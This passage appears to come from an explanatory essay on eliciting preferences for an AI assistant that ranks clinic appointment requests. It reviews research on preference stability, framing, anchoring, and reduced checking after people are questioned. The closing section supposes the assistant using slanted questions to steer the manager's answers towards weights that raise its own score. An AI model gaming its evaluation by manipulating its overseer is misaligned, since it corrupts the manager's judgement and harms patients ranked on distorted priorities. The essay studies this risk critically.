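Both results assume that the mentor's policy is fixed, that advice about one case is nearly as safe in a similar one, and that the agent can measure similarity. These assumptions can fail when the clinic's assistant moves. A second manager is a different mentor, so the first manager's advice may be wrong even for an identical request. And if the assistant records only urgency and waiting time, it can't tell a child's request with scores of 6 and 4 from an adult's with the same scores. It would find a perfect match among its earlier cases and have no reason to ask. Plaut and colleagues similarly warn that if the risk of cancer jumps once a spot on an X-ray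 is larger than 3 mm, a description that treats 3 mm and 3.1 mm as nearly the same will mislead the agent.

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) uses an agent's expectations instead of a measure of similarity. True rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent considers a very large loss possible. After long experience of good rewards, it stops expecting that loss in familiar situations. In a new situation it can't rule the loss out, so the value it expects falls, and if that value drops below a fixed threshold, the agent must hand control to a mentor. It also hands over control at random times, less and less often, to learn from what mentors do. Ebtekar and Cohen prove that, for a broad class of simple events, the agent never causes one before a mentor has.

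The proof requires safe mentors and an agent that initially gives the true environment a nonzero probability. The ideal agent can't be computed, so a working version would only approximate it. Even in the ideal case, the protection covers only the first time something happens. Once the receptionist has moved one child ahead of an adult, the theorem no longer stops the agent from doing the same, even though one example gives it little guidance on when that is right.

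If no mentor is available, the agent could decline to act. *Learning When Not to Learn* (2025) studies an agent that can always abstain for a safe reward of zero but risks losses of any size when it acts. It acts, and so learns, only when it can guarantee that an error would not be catastrophic. The proof applies to inputs that keep coming from the same source, but a new setting changes the source. Abstaining may also be less safe at a clinic than in the model, since patients are left waiting when nobody ranks their requests.

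### What would justify wider use

Before the assistant ranks anything at the second clinic, its developers can check whether the rankings there depend on anything the old answers left open. They can take a month of the clinic's past requests and sort them under every plausible value of w. If nearly all pairs of requests stay in the same order, the uncertainty about w matters little, although the formula may still lack a consideration that is important at that clinic. If many pairs switch places, the assistant should ask the second clinic's manager about them.

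The developers can then run the assistant silently, with it and the staff ranking the same new requests and the staff not seeing its list. The developers should judge its accuracy on the pairs whose order depends on w. Of the 780 pairs in a morning's list, perhaps 700 have the same order at any w, so an assistant that got all of the other 80 wrong would still agree with the staff on about 90% of pairs. The developers should also compare the assistant with simple alternatives, such as a plain queue or the average weights of other clinics, for the same reason that Su and colleagues compared GPT-5 with the most common answer.

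Detecting rare but serious errors takes a larger sample than most trials provide. If the assistant made one in 1% of cases, 300 randomly chosen cases would still contain none about 5% of the time, so a clean record over 50 cases is weak evidence that it doesn't make such errors. Developers also have to recalibrate when the assistant asks, using cases from the new setting. This can be fairly quick. Ren and colleagues labelled their calibration cases in an hour and a half for single-step tasks and about four hours for longer ones. The developers should also include some kinds of requests that the assistant has never handled, to see whether it asks about them.

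To check the manager's hypothetical answers, the assistant can save what she says about imagined pairs and compare it with what she decides when similar requests arrive. If the two often disagree, her hypothetical answers are a poor reason to extend the assistant's use. An occasional reversal is weaker evidence, since people's answers to the same question also vary.

It helps to lift one limit at a time, because if the assistant moves to a second clinic and starts booking appointments in the same week, a rise in complaints could come from either change. The receptionist's approval should be removed last, since it keeps mistakes about w reversible while the assistant meets new patients and staff. Her past approvals are weak evidence for removing it, because they may reveal little about w. A better test is to have her rank some of the lists herself before she sees the assistant's versions,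 and count how often the differences would have changed who got a slot.

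## Do the answers report preferences people already had?

Applying the manager's answers to a second clinic, or even to next month's requests, makes sense only if she would give the same answers again. She may pick A over B because she has believed for years that urgent cases come first. Her answer may instead be a constructed preference, formed while she read the question. She may have no view and pick A to get the morning's list out. Or she may think "first" means the patient the receptionist should telephone first, and so sincerely answer a different question. In all four cases, the assistant records "A" and moves its estimate of w by the same amount.

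Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, draw similar distinctions among the ratings that developers use to train chatbots. They call an answer with no preference behind it a non-attitude. In their view, developers have worked hard on combining people's ratings but have rarely checked whether the ratings express preferences. A single answer can't show whether there is a preference behind it. Finding out requires asking again, at another time, in other words or by another method, and seeing what changes.

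### Evidence from surveys and bets

The oldest evidence comes from political surveys, where Philip Converse reported in 1964 that people's answers to the same questions at different times correlated only weakly on several issues. Ghafouri and colleagues infer from this that many respondents had no stable opinion to report. People without an opinion may still answer to cooperate or to avoid looking ignorant. The distribution of answers changes a great deal when a survey offers "I don't know" as an option.

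Answers can also be steady and still contradict each other. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of preference between bids and choices in gambling decisions*, had people choose between pairs of bets and later put a price on each bet separately. One bet in each pair was likelier to win, and the other offered a larger prize. People who chose the likelier bet often put a higher price on the other one. In an interview that Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed, a student discussed his answers to these two bets:

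| | Long shot | Safe bet |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of winning | 11/36 to win 1,600 points | 35/36 to win 400 points |
| Otherwise | Lose 150 points | Lose 100 points |
| Average result | 385 points | 386 points |
| His three bids | 500, 650, 550 | 400, 400, 400 |
| Times he chose it | 0 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

He would have looked consistent if asked only for bids or only for choices, because the contradiction appears only when we compare the two. Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation is that people who set a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it downwards, so the prize has the most influence on the price. A choice between two bets has no such starting point. In *Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*, Lichtenstein and Slovic reported that the reversals also appeared among gamblers at a Las Vegas casino.

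Wording can also change which option people prefer. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed in 1981 that most people preferred to save 200 out of 600 lives for certain when the options were worded in terms of lives saved, but preferred to gamble when the same options were worded in terms of deaths.

Such findings led to the view, described in *The construction of preference* (Slovic, 1995), that people often construct their preferences as they answer. Theories of rational choice assume that equivalent ways of asking will produce the same ordering of preferences, which psychologists call procedure invariance. Slovic asks in what sense preferences exist if different methods produce different orderings. People's preferences may also change while they are making a decision (Simon, 2008), so they can answer the same question differently at the start and at the end.

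The clinic could run into the same problem. Suppose the assistant shows the manager request A, with urgency 8 and waiting score 3, and asks what waiting score would give a request with urgency 4 the same priority. She says 7, which implies that w is 0.5. Request B has urgency 4 and a waiting score of 9, so by that answer it should go ahead of A. But when she sees A and B side by side, she picks A, which implies that w is above 0.6. No value of w fits both answers. If she repeats them every week, a response model that treats her errors as random will keep estimating a compromise that she has never expressed.

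### The same kidney decisions, up to ten times

Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024), in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, tested how consistently people make a decision much like the clinic's. They recruited 30 people for one study and 82 for another, and asked them in up to ten sessions over two weeks which of two patients should receive a kidney. Each session had 60 questions. Six pairs of patients appeared in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled to make them harder to recognise. The analysis covers the people who answered at least half of the questions, 19 in the first study and 52 in the second.

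For each repeated pair, the researchers counted how often people went against their own more frequent choice. This happened in at most 1% of answers on pairs where almost everybody agreed, and in 10 to 14% of answers on the four pairs that divided people most, although the paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 18%. Someone whose answers split 86 to 14 would contradict herself about 24% of the time if asked twice. In the larger study, 47 of the 52 people changed their answer on at least one of the six pairs.

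Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. People took longer over answers that went against their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds compared with 9.1 for one pair. In the larger study, a pop-up asked them to confirm each choice, and they went back in fewer than 2% of trials. The number of differences between the patients doesn't explain much either, since one pair differed in all five features and still got the same choice 99% of the time. A person's answers varied more when the two patients scored closer together under that person's own estimated weights.

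The response curve predicts the same pattern even for someone whose weights never change, so settled preferences and ordinary error could explain the answers to the repeated pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues looked for stronger evidence by fitting a separate model to each person's answers from each session. Two models of the same person made the same prediction for about 80% of all possible pairs of patients. For artificial respondents who followed a fixed rule, the figure was about 88%. The researchers took this as a sign that real people changed how they decided from one session to the next. But the artificial respondents never made mistakes, so ordinary human errors when a choice was close could explain some or all of the eight-point gap.

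Whatever the cause, answers vary most on close pairs, and the assistant could often learn most about w from those pairs. In simulations by Keswani and colleagues, actively choosing questions helped little when the weights varied from one question to the next. Someone's answers may also change while her view stays stable, because she is indifferent between two patients. The choice still matters to the patients, though, and a clinic that asks only once lets a passing mood determine it. It is uncertain how large the problem would be with a real manager, because the participants were mostly in the United States and had no stake in the outcome.

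### Testing ratings for consistency

Ghafouri and colleagues applied similar tests to two existing datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot replies. In PluriHarms, 100 people used a scale from 0 to 100 to rate how harmful requests to a chatbot were.

They found 44 cases in PRISM where one person rated the same reply from the same model more than once and gave scores at least 15 points apart. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as measurement failures, such as not reading the reply, and 1 as a real but unsettled view. One person rated the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave scores of 87 and 54 to a noncommittal answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A reader could find that answer either balanced or evasive.

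The labels depend on what the researchers thought a person could plausibly care about. Because they examined only inconsistent cases, the proportions don't measure how common non-attitudes are overall. PRISM participants also typically saw several replies to the same opening message, so they may have scored the greeting inconsistently simply because they compared it with different replies each time.

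The wording test used three pairs of PluriHarms requests that the researchers considered equivalent. In 16.7% of 281 comparisons, a person's two ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a reactor's safety systems and 0 to a reworded version. The rewording lowered the average rating for that request from 80 to 65. For a pair of requests about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of people shifted by more than 30 points, but the shifts cancelled out and the averages were 48 and 49. Shifts like these could leave a model of the average person accurate, but not a model of one particular person.

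Some of those people may have had a good reason to change their answers. One of the two app requests ruled out exploiting any weaknesses and the other asked for detailed steps, though a single researcher had judged them equivalent.

In the paper's most striking result, removing the least consistent raters flips the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. This result relies on a looser measure of consistency, which compares the spread of a person's ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread across random requests. Someone who considers one privacy request harmless and another serious can therefore count as inconsistent without contradicting herself. The flips also come from simulated panels of only five raters. In the detailed results, the verdict changed for 17 requests when the panels came from the more consistent half of raters, and for 11 when they came from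 the less consistent half.

The more consistent half also rated requests as 13 points more harmful on average. Besides removing noise, filtering by consistency would therefore give stricter people more say over what counts as harmful. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering would improve the trained model.

They also surveyed 15 people to look for wording effects outside the two datasets. Two of them (about 13%) gave scores at least 15 points apart to requests that differed only in wording. The shift was statistically reliable for only one of the two pairs of requests. They also report an average shift of 17.7 points, which is hard to reconcile with only two people moving by 15 or more. The survey shows little about how common the effect is.

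The paper's practical advice doesn't depend on that survey. It recommends repeating 5 to 8% of questions, with at least 20 others between a question and its repeat, until each person has answered at least 15 repeats. If the clinic's manager answers one question a day and the assistant repeats 5% of them, reaching 15 repeats will take 300 working days. To reach 15 in a three-month trial, about a quarter of the questions would have to be repeats.

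Repeating a question won't reveal that someone has misunderstood it. A manager who always takes "first" to mean the first to telephone will pass every consistency test. Ghafouri and colleagues describe raters who each take "helpful" to mean something different, such as informative, emotionally supportive or practical, and apply their own reading consistently. To detect a misunderstanding, the assistant has to ask the manager what she took the question to mean, or have her explain a choice.

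### Stating priorities and making choices

The manager could write down her priorities instead of choosing between requests. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared the two approaches with 267 people. Each person chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, wrote instructions for an AI agent that would choose on their behalf, and then made 13 more choices. Claude Opus 4.5 tried to predict the later choices from different kinds of information.

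| What the model received | Later choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Nothing about the person | 65% |
| The person's written instructions | 71% |
| The person's 13 earlier choices | 74% |
| Instructions that Claude wrote from those choices | 73% |

Two carefully selected choices worked as well as the instructions people wrote, but two easy choices did not. Instructions that Claude wrote to describe the choices worked about as well as the choices themselves, so language itself wasn't the obstacle. Claude's instructions averaged 1,546 characters, compared with 239 for people's own.

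Choices had the largest advantage among people who departed from the standard theory of decisions under risk. For example, someone might take a sure prize over an 80% chance of a bigger one, but prefer a 20% chance of the bigger prize to a 25% chance of the smaller. Such a pattern is easier to show through choices than to describe. People were also poor judges of which method suited them. When one method did better, 56% picked it, which is not reliably different from guessing.

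The comparison favours choices in one respect, because it measures success by how well a method predicts more choices of the same kind. The earlier choices of the student with the two bets would have predicted his later ones well, but they disagreed with his own prices. Similarly, the manager might write that nobody should wait more than ten weeks and then keep picking the more urgent request. Her past choices would predict her next one better than the rule would, but the rule could be what she would defend to a patient.

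Unless someone decides which kind of information should count, the choice is left to the language model. When Ellis and Huang gave models both kinds and the two conflicted, Claude followed the written instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time.

People's statements and choices can also seem to conflict because the system measures the wrong thing. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) reanalysed data from PRISM, where 1,396 people had rated the importance of seven qualities, such as being factual, before scoring 29,347 replies. The researchers first measured each quality by a feature of the text, such as the number of numerals and capitalised words for factual content. By these measures, people who called a quality important gave it no more weight in their scores, on average, than others did.

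They then measured the qualities by other participants' impressions of each chatbot, and stated priorities did match the scores. Each standard deviation of stated importance added 0.85 rating points to the weight people gave a quality, compared with 0.00 for the text features. That is still a small effect on a 100-point scale. Length, which was not in the survey, had a much larger effect. Replies one standard deviation longer scored 5.6 points higher.

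The clinic's assistant could make the same mistake. Suppose the manager says urgency matters most, meaning how much pain a patient is in, but the intake form scores urgency by diagnosis. Her choices will seem to ignore urgency, and the assistant will lower w when it should correct u.

Specific requests were more informative than general priorities. People who had asked for shorter replies in earlier conversations gave length less weight in later ones. But the median participant had only six conversations, and no kind of personal information improved predictions of participants' choices by more than 0.13 percentage points. A better model of people in general improved these predictions by 1.11 points.

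### When variable answers are still evidence

A defender of preference data can reply that variable answers still carry information. If the manager picks A on 75% of occasions, she has a weak preference for A, which the response curve can represent as a difference of 1.1 points when b = 1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this reading for constructed preferences when the variation comes from considerations that legitimately matter. For example, the manager may answer one morning just after speaking to a patient in pain, and the next morning just after speaking to someone who has waited since spring. Pain and waiting time are both relevant, so the split in her answers gives some evidence of how she weighs them.

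People with stable preferences can also give unsteady answers. Chen and colleagues used two random halves of each person's conversations to estimate how much weight that person gave to features such as length. The two estimates correlated at only 0.02 on average. But each person had so few conversations that the correlations were almost as low in simulations where people had stable differences of the size the data suggested. Converse's weak correlations and the inconsistent ratings in PRISM therefore don't prove that the answers reflect nothing stable.

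The reply fails for a manager with no view at all. Suppose the assistant asks her about A and B ten times, and she answers by tossing a coin that lands five times each way. With b = 1 and its usual three candidates for w, the assistant would assign a probability of 96% to w = 0.5. It would be almost certain of her values after observing only coin tosses, and would rank other requests with that confidence.

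Offering "I have no view" as an answer would prevent this. That answer should leave w unchanged, whereas "About Equal" moves w towards 0.6.

The reply also fails when answers vary with the form of the question. If the manager tends to pick whichever request appears on the left, the assistant can shuffle the sides, estimate the size of the tendency and subtract it, since nobody thinks the side of the screen should matter. The effect of wording is harder to correct. "Who should go first?" and "Who should wait?" may bring out different weights, and neither question is a neutral baseline for correcting the other. Pooling the answers doesn't solve this, because if the assistant asks one question twenty times and the other once, its estimate of w will mostly reflect the wording it used more often.

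### What the value model should store

An assistant can represent a settled preference with a weight and a measure of uncertainty. When a preference isn't settled, the assistant needs to keep some record of the question as well as the answer.

| What the answer was | What would suggest it | What to store |
|---|---|---|
| A settled preference | The same choice weeks later, in other words and by another method | An update to w, with its uncertainty |
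| A constructed preference | Answers that shift with the method, the wording or whatever came to mind | Each answer with its question and her reasons, and a range for w that covers the different methods |
| No preference | "I have no view", or answers that look random even on repeats | No update to w, and a note that the clinic has no policy on such cases |
| An answer to a different question | An explanation that doesn't match what the assistant meant to ask | The question she actually answered, with no update to w until she has answered the intended one |

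These signs can mislead, because a manager with a weak preference might give the same ten answers as she would by flipping a coin. The assistant may have to ask her whether she has a view, or keep both possibilities open.

The manager implied a w of 0.5 by one method and more than 0.6 by another, so the assistant could treat w as anywhere between 0.5 and 0.8. It can still rank every pair whose order stays the same across that range. A and B tie at 0.6, so it should leave that pair to her and show her the two conflicting answers. If she then settles on a view, the assistant should store it as a new answer with its own date, because it can't assume she held that view a month ago. Asking again some weeks later would give evidence of whether the view has lasted.

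## Does being asked change what people want or how they judge the result?

If the manager picks A one week and B another, she may have wavered, but the first question may also have distorted her answer, changed what she wants, or changed how carefully she checks the assistant's work. The table shows how each effect would look for a manager whose w was 0.7 before anybody asked.

| Effect of the question | Her weight w | What her answer implies | Her checking of the list |
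|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.7 | 0.7 | As before |
| Distorted answer | 0.7 | 0.5 | As before |
| Preference shift | Moves to 0.5 and stays there | 0.5 | As before |
| Less checking | 0.7 | 0.7 | Less careful |

A distorted answer puts a mistake in the value model but doesn't change the manager. If the question changes her preferences, the value model describes her correctly only because of that change. If she checks less, the estimate of w may be perfect, but harm comes from other mistakes on the list that she would once have caught.

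At first, the assistant can't tell whether a manager's answer is distorted or her preference has shifted. To find out, someone has to ask her again later in different words, or watch what she decides when nobody is asking. Showing that the question caused a lasting shift is even harder, because it requires a comparison with managers who were never asked, and the usual way to learn what those managers want is to ask them. Experimenters get around this by asking only some participants the early question and asking everyone the final one.

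### Drawing attention and leaving things out

A question can give extra weight to whatever it mentions. Asking "A's patient is in a lot of pain. Who should go first?" doesn't change the urgency score, but it makes the manager think more about pain. If the reminder doubles the weight of urgency relative to waiting time, a manager who normally gives urgency a weight of w = 0.5 will answer as if w were 0.67, and A will go ahead of B. The effect may well fade within hours, but a reminder every morning is more likely to make the extra weight a habit.

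A closed set of options can do harm by leaving out reasons that matter to the person answering. The manager put F ahead of the more urgent E because the clinic had already postponed F twice. If she could only click on a request, and the formula didn't include postponements, that choice would lower an average estimate of w from 0.50 to 0.42. The assistant would wrongly conclude that she cares less about urgency, even though she answered honestly. After months of choosing between "urgency" and "waiting time", she might also start to think about patients in only those terms. That would be a preference shift, though this is a guess.

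### Training people to answer as the model assumes

When people's answers don't fit the response model, researchers usually try to improve the model. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change the answers instead. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual method of training AI systems on people's ratings.)

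Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle on a grid, where the vehicle loses points for moving and earns them for reaching a goal. Under one response model, people prefer the path that collected more points. Under another, they prefer the path with less regret, meaning the points the vehicle gave up compared with the best it could have done. A vehicle that picks up a coin while driving away from the goal does well on points but badly on regret.

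The clinic has the same ambiguity. Suppose the assistant asks the manager which of two past mornings went better. On one, few requests came in and everyone got a slot. On the other, there were twice as many requests as slots, and the receptionist chose well who got one. A manager who judges by results picks the first morning, and one who judges by decisions picks the second. If the assistant assumes the wrong standard, it will draw the wrong conclusion about w.

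Showing people the points or the regret for each path moved their answers towards the model based on that number, although nobody told them to use it. Teaching people to calculate points or regret, with ten people in each group, also moved their answers this way. When people were taught with one game and then asked about another, the training still worked for points but not for regret, perhaps because learning to calculate regret tired them out.

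The researchers also tested changing only the question's wording, with nine people in each group. Replacing "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" moved answers slightly towards the points model. "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no reliable effect. In a version of the game that involved chance, a question meant to move answers towards a third model reliably moved them towards the regret model instead. Designers can evidently change answers through wording without being able to predict which way the answers will move.

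In most of the experiments, the system learned a better reward function from the altered answers. An exception was the group trained to add up points in the same game. Their answers fitted the points model much better, but the system learned less from them than from untrained people's answers.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues could check this because they had taught everyone the scoring beforehand, so they knew which values the answers should reflect. Nobody has that knowledge of the manager's true values. Suppose she believes that anyone with a waiting score of 8 or more should go first, and the clinic trains her to add up weighted scores. Her answers will fit the formula and no longer show her rule. A better fit after training is therefore weak evidence that the assistant understands her better. The experiments also held people's values fixed by design, so they can't show whether such training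 changes what people want.

### Anchors and earlier answers

Suppose the assistant asks a manager, "Would you give urgency more than 80% of the weight?" and then, "How much would you give it?" The 80% is an anchor, a number that may pull the manager's answer closer to it. A slider already set to 80% also makes that number the default, which the manager can accept by doing nothing.

Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec (2003), in *Coherent Arbitrariness*, tested anchors that obviously contained no information. They asked 55 business students whether they would buy each of six products for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number. The students then named the most they would pay, knowing that they might have to buy something. For a cordless keyboard, students whose two digits were in the top fifth offered $56 on average, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16.

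Almost all of the students still valued the keyboard above a trackball and a highly rated wine above a lesser one. The prices were arbitrary but consistent with one another. Ariely and colleagues suggest that people's first answer in an unfamiliar area is easy to influence, and that they make their later answers consistent with it.

In a further experiment that supports this account, 44 students set the payment they would require to listen to each of three unpleasant sounds. Before pricing each sound, they considered a hypothetical payment for it. These payments were 10, 50 and then 90 cents for one group, and the reverse for the other. By the third sound, everyone had seen the same three amounts, but those who had started at 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, while those who had started at 10 asked for 45. The first amount affected their answers more than the most recent one, even though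 it had concerned a different sound.

Anchoring is a problem for the consistency tests that Ghafouri and colleagues recommend. If the assistant's first question anchors the manager at w = 0.8, her later answers may agree with that figure and with each other. She would then pass every repeated test, and the assistant would become more confident in a weight that came from its own first question.

Asking people to compare options may distort their answers less than asking them for a number. In an experiment with 90 students, those with high social security digits asked to be paid $5.76 on average to hear a sound, and those with low digits asked for $3.55. But when they ranked the sound against annoyances such as missing a bus, the digits made no detectable difference. The digits seem to have changed the price students named but not how much they disliked the sound, which would make the price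 a distorted answer. The ranking was a coarse measure, though, and could have missed a change small enough to go undetected but large enough to decide a choice between two options.

Later research has found weaker anchoring than these experiments suggest. In *One Swallow Doesn't Make a Summer*, Maniadis, Tufano and List tried to repeat one of the results, judged that the attempt had failed, and urged caution about first findings in general. Uri, Joe and Leif (2013) replied on the blog Data Colada, in *Forthcoming in the American Economic Review*, that the new data were entirely consistent with the original. *The robustness of anchoring effects on preferential judgments* (Yoon, Fong and Dimoka, 2019) describes anchoring effects as robust in classic tasks but the evidence on preferences as inconsistent.

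Maniadis's meta-analysis of 53 studies, *Anchoring in Economics*, found a moderate overall correlation between anchors and prices, smaller than in the early studies. In the product experiment, the correlations ranged from 0.32 to 0.52. The effect was larger outside the laboratory and when the anchor was not random. A weight suggested by the clinic's assistant would be neither random nor in a laboratory, so it might influence the manager's answer more than a social security number would. Some of that influence could be reasonable, because the manager may take the suggestion as advice based on other clinics.

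### Does the change last?

The experiments with sounds took about 25 minutes, so they show that an early answer affects later ones within a session, but not that anyone's preferences were different a week later. Li and colleagues saw no shift after GPT-4's interviews, but they also measured judgements soon afterwards.

Psychologists have followed people for longer in studies of the question-behaviour effect, in which asking people about a behaviour can change whether they do it. Anthony Greenwald and colleagues reported in 1987 that students who had predicted whether they would vote were more likely to turn out. Vicki Morwitz and colleagues reported in 1993 that asking people whether they intended to buy a car made them more likely to buy one in the following months. A later, larger trial did not find the effect on voting, and reviews that pool many studies have found that the average effect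 on behaviour is small.

Even a reliable effect of this kind wouldn't show whether preferences had changed. Someone who buys a car after a survey may have come to want one, or the survey may have reminded her of a plan she already had. After the assistant asks the clinic manager about long-waiting patients, she might start moving them up the list, either because she now cares more about waiting time or because she used to forget to check it.

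People may also have no settled preference before they are asked. In *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value*, Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec report three studies in which some people had no prior sense of whether an experience was good or bad, even after sampling it. If the manager formed a view of postponed patients only when asked, there is no earlier view to compare it with.

### Checking the result less closely

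The experiment by Zheng and colleagues gives more direct evidence about the third effect. Each of the 180 participants worked through three everyday decisions, such as buying and installing a smart lock. Each decision had three parts, and each part had a fixed requirement and an open preference. For example, the lock had to be installed within a week, but participants could choose to install it themselves or pay for an installation visit.

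Half of the participants received a recommendation straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, covering two of the three parts, and the recommendation followed their answers. The researchers assembled all the recommendations from prewritten paragraphs to keep the text similar in both groups. One of the three recommendations met every requirement, and each of the others broke one. In one faulty paragraph, the assistant respected a participant's wish to fit the lock but recommended a bracket that would take two weeks to arrive. Participants could find every planted error by comparing the recommendation with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

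People who had answered questions spent an average of 55 seconds reading a recommendation, compared with 81 seconds for the others. The gap was about as wide when the recommendation contained no error. People who had answered questions also accepted 60% of all recommendations unchanged, compared with 46% for the others.

For people who had answered questions, one error was in a part the assistant had asked about and the other in the part it hadn't asked about. The next table covers only the faulty recommendations.

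| What participants did | No questions | Error away from the questions | Error near a question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the whole recommendation unchanged | 39% | 43% | 60% |
| Accepted the faulty paragraph | 57% | 59% | 72% |
| Named the error when asking for changes | 38% | 37% | 23% |
| Said afterwards that they had noticed it | 50% | 43% | 37% |

People who answered questions accepted errors far from those questions about as often as people who answered none. Almost all of the extra errors they accepted were in the parts the assistant had asked about. The difference in acceptance between errors near the questions and errors far from them was statistically reliable in every row except the last, where people were relying on memory.

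Zheng and colleagues suggest that answering a question makes that part of the decision feel settled. People who answered questions felt better understood and saw less need to double-check, although they didn't trust the assistant more. The tailored text may also have contributed, and so may familiarity, since people read faster about options they have already considered.

Some of the extra acceptance was justified. Requests for changes based on personal taste fell from 19% to 11% of recommendations, presumably because the tailored ones suited people better. People named the planted error 30% of the time with questions and 38% without, a difference that could be due to chance. The evidence that questions make people miss errors therefore depends mostly on the comparison between near and distant errors.

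These figures measure reliance, meaning how readily people use what the assistant gives them. The researchers didn't compare what people wanted before and after the questions, so the experiment provides no evidence that their preferences changed. Participants had nothing to lose by accepting a bad plan, and every planted error broke a stated requirement. In a pilot with 21 people, six spotted an error of this kind and only one spotted a factual error, so factual errors could be even harder to catch.

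A similar mistake could happen at the clinic with a patient who needs the Thursday interpreter. The assistant asks the manager whether this patient or another should get the next free slot, follows her answer, and books the patient for Tuesday. The manager sees that the assistant followed her choice and doesn't notice the day. The receptionist, who normally checks the list, hasn't answered any questions. She might still check less closely if she knows the manager decided the order, but the experiment didn't test this.

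Less checking also affects what the assistant learns. People asked for changes to 61% of the faulty recommendations when they had answered no questions, and to 48% when they had answered some. A developer who measured error by requests for changes would conclude that errors had fallen by about a fifth, even though all of these recommendations were wrong. The assistant will make the same mistake if it treats an unchanged list as approval of its estimate of w.

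### Helping people form a preference

*Beyond expert users* (Saracay, Schmidt and Guestrin, 2026) argues that influencing people as little as possible, as these results might suggest an assistant should, would fail the many people who don't yet know enough to have a preference. A first-time buyer of hiking boots can't say how deep the tread should be if she has never heard that it matters. Asking her about it achieves nothing until the assistant has shown or explained to her why it matters.

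The features of a choice can be divided into three kinds, taken from economics. People can judge a search feature, such as price, as soon as someone asks. They need examples to judge an experience feature and an explanation to judge a credence feature. A clinic's manager, for example, may know at once whether children should go first. She may have to look at some real requests before she can decide how much a second postponement matters, and she can't weigh a new risk score until someone explains what it predicts.

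The researchers asked 25 people about ten features of a sweater. Every participant asked for examples or an explanation for at least one feature. Afterwards, they stated a preference in 85% of the cases where they had asked for examples and 75% where they had asked for an explanation. The researchers counted any written preference as a success, so these figures may include preferences that people made up to be cooperative. Nobody checked whether the preferences lasted.

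Their benchmark, CoShop, tests whether language-model agents give this kind of help. Each simulated user has a target product that a real person bought or rated highly. The user starts out aware of only a few preferences and gains others when the agent asks, shows or explains in the right way. After up to five turns, the agent recommends five products and the user picks one. The agent succeeds if the user picks the target.

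The best scores among the five models tested were 56% for clothing, reached by GPT-5.2, 46% for films and 20% for books. Claude Sonnet 4.6 succeeded 94% of the time when it had the user's full preferences from the start, compared with 28% after a conversation. The models asked plenty of questions and showed examples, but none volunteered explanations of technical features, even though their instructions summarised the theory. Newer models have since replaced these, so current assistants may do better.

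Replacing an agent's descriptions of its examples with complete ones raised GPT-4.1 mini's average success from 36% to 46%. *AcCoRD* (2026), another benchmark that includes shopping, similarly gives its simulated users some "triggered" preferences for niche options they would be unlikely to think of unprompted.

CoShop makes a good case that agents help too little, but it can't show that their help is harmless. A simulated user who learns about a feature always comes to want whatever the target product has, so a slanted explanation of a fabric would produce the same preference as a fair one. Simulated users also never revise a preference once they have it, which Saracay and colleagues acknowledge is a simplification. Real people's preferences aren't set by a target product, so an explanation that helps them form a preference can also influence which one they form.

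### Two versions of one explanation

Suppose the manager doesn't know what a waiting score means, and the assistant could explain it in either of two ways:

- Each point is one week. A has waited three weeks and B has waited nine. Whoever misses this slot will wait about another week.
- Each point is one week. B has already waited nine weeks, three times as long as A, and could now face a tenth.

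Both are true, and both teach her what the score means. The second leaves out that A would also wait another week.

One way to separate teaching from steering is to supply the missing fact and see whether people change their answers. Suppose managers answer as if w were 0.7 before any explanation, 0.6 after the first version and 0.4 after the second. If those who read the second version return to 0.6 when they learn that A would wait too, then understanding the score accounts for a change of 0.1 and the omission accounts for the other 0.2. The test needs separate groups of managers because reading the second version would affect how a manager responds to the first.

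If the managers stay at 0.4, the result is harder to interpret, because they may have found the comparison between nine weeks and three persuasive, or they may be sticking to their earlier answer. It would help to test the opposite slant too, with a version that dwells on A's pain and omits B's extra week. If the two groups still disagree on average once everyone has the same facts, the slant they started with is still affecting their answers.

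Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish permissible preference change from manipulation. They note that people have preferences about how their preferences form, and meta-preferences about what those preferences should be. Under one of the accounts they draw on, influence is manipulative if it doesn't engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Under another, a change is objectionable if people can't understand it because they were unaware of the process.

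The second explanation is a borderline case by these standards. The manager can reflect on every word she reads, but not on a fact she doesn't know is missing. Whether she would object may also depend on who is speaking. She might accept the same sentence from a doctor she knows is worried about the waiting list, but resent it from an assistant she had assumed was neutral.

Checking explanations one at a time can also miss a pattern across them. An assistant that explains the waiting score fairly every morning but never explains the urgency score could move her towards favouring waiting time. Each explanation would pass the test of adding the missing facts, because the omission is in which scores the assistant chooses to explain. That choice needs particular scrutiny if some values of w would make the assistant's own results look better.

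## Can a system gain by steering the answers it receives?

Some values of w are easier for the clinic's assistant to satisfy than others. It can calculate waiting times exactly from the booking dates, but urgency scores come from an intake form that patients often fill in badly. Suppose the assistant would put 95% of pairs in the right order if only waiting time counted, and 80% if only urgency counted. Suppose also that the clinic scores the assistant on how well its lists match the priorities the assistant has learned. If managers put waiting time first half the time in reply to a neutral question, the expected score is 87.5%. If a slanted question that dwells on B's nine-week wait raises that share to 70%, the expected score rises to 90.5%, even though the assistant is no better at ranking.

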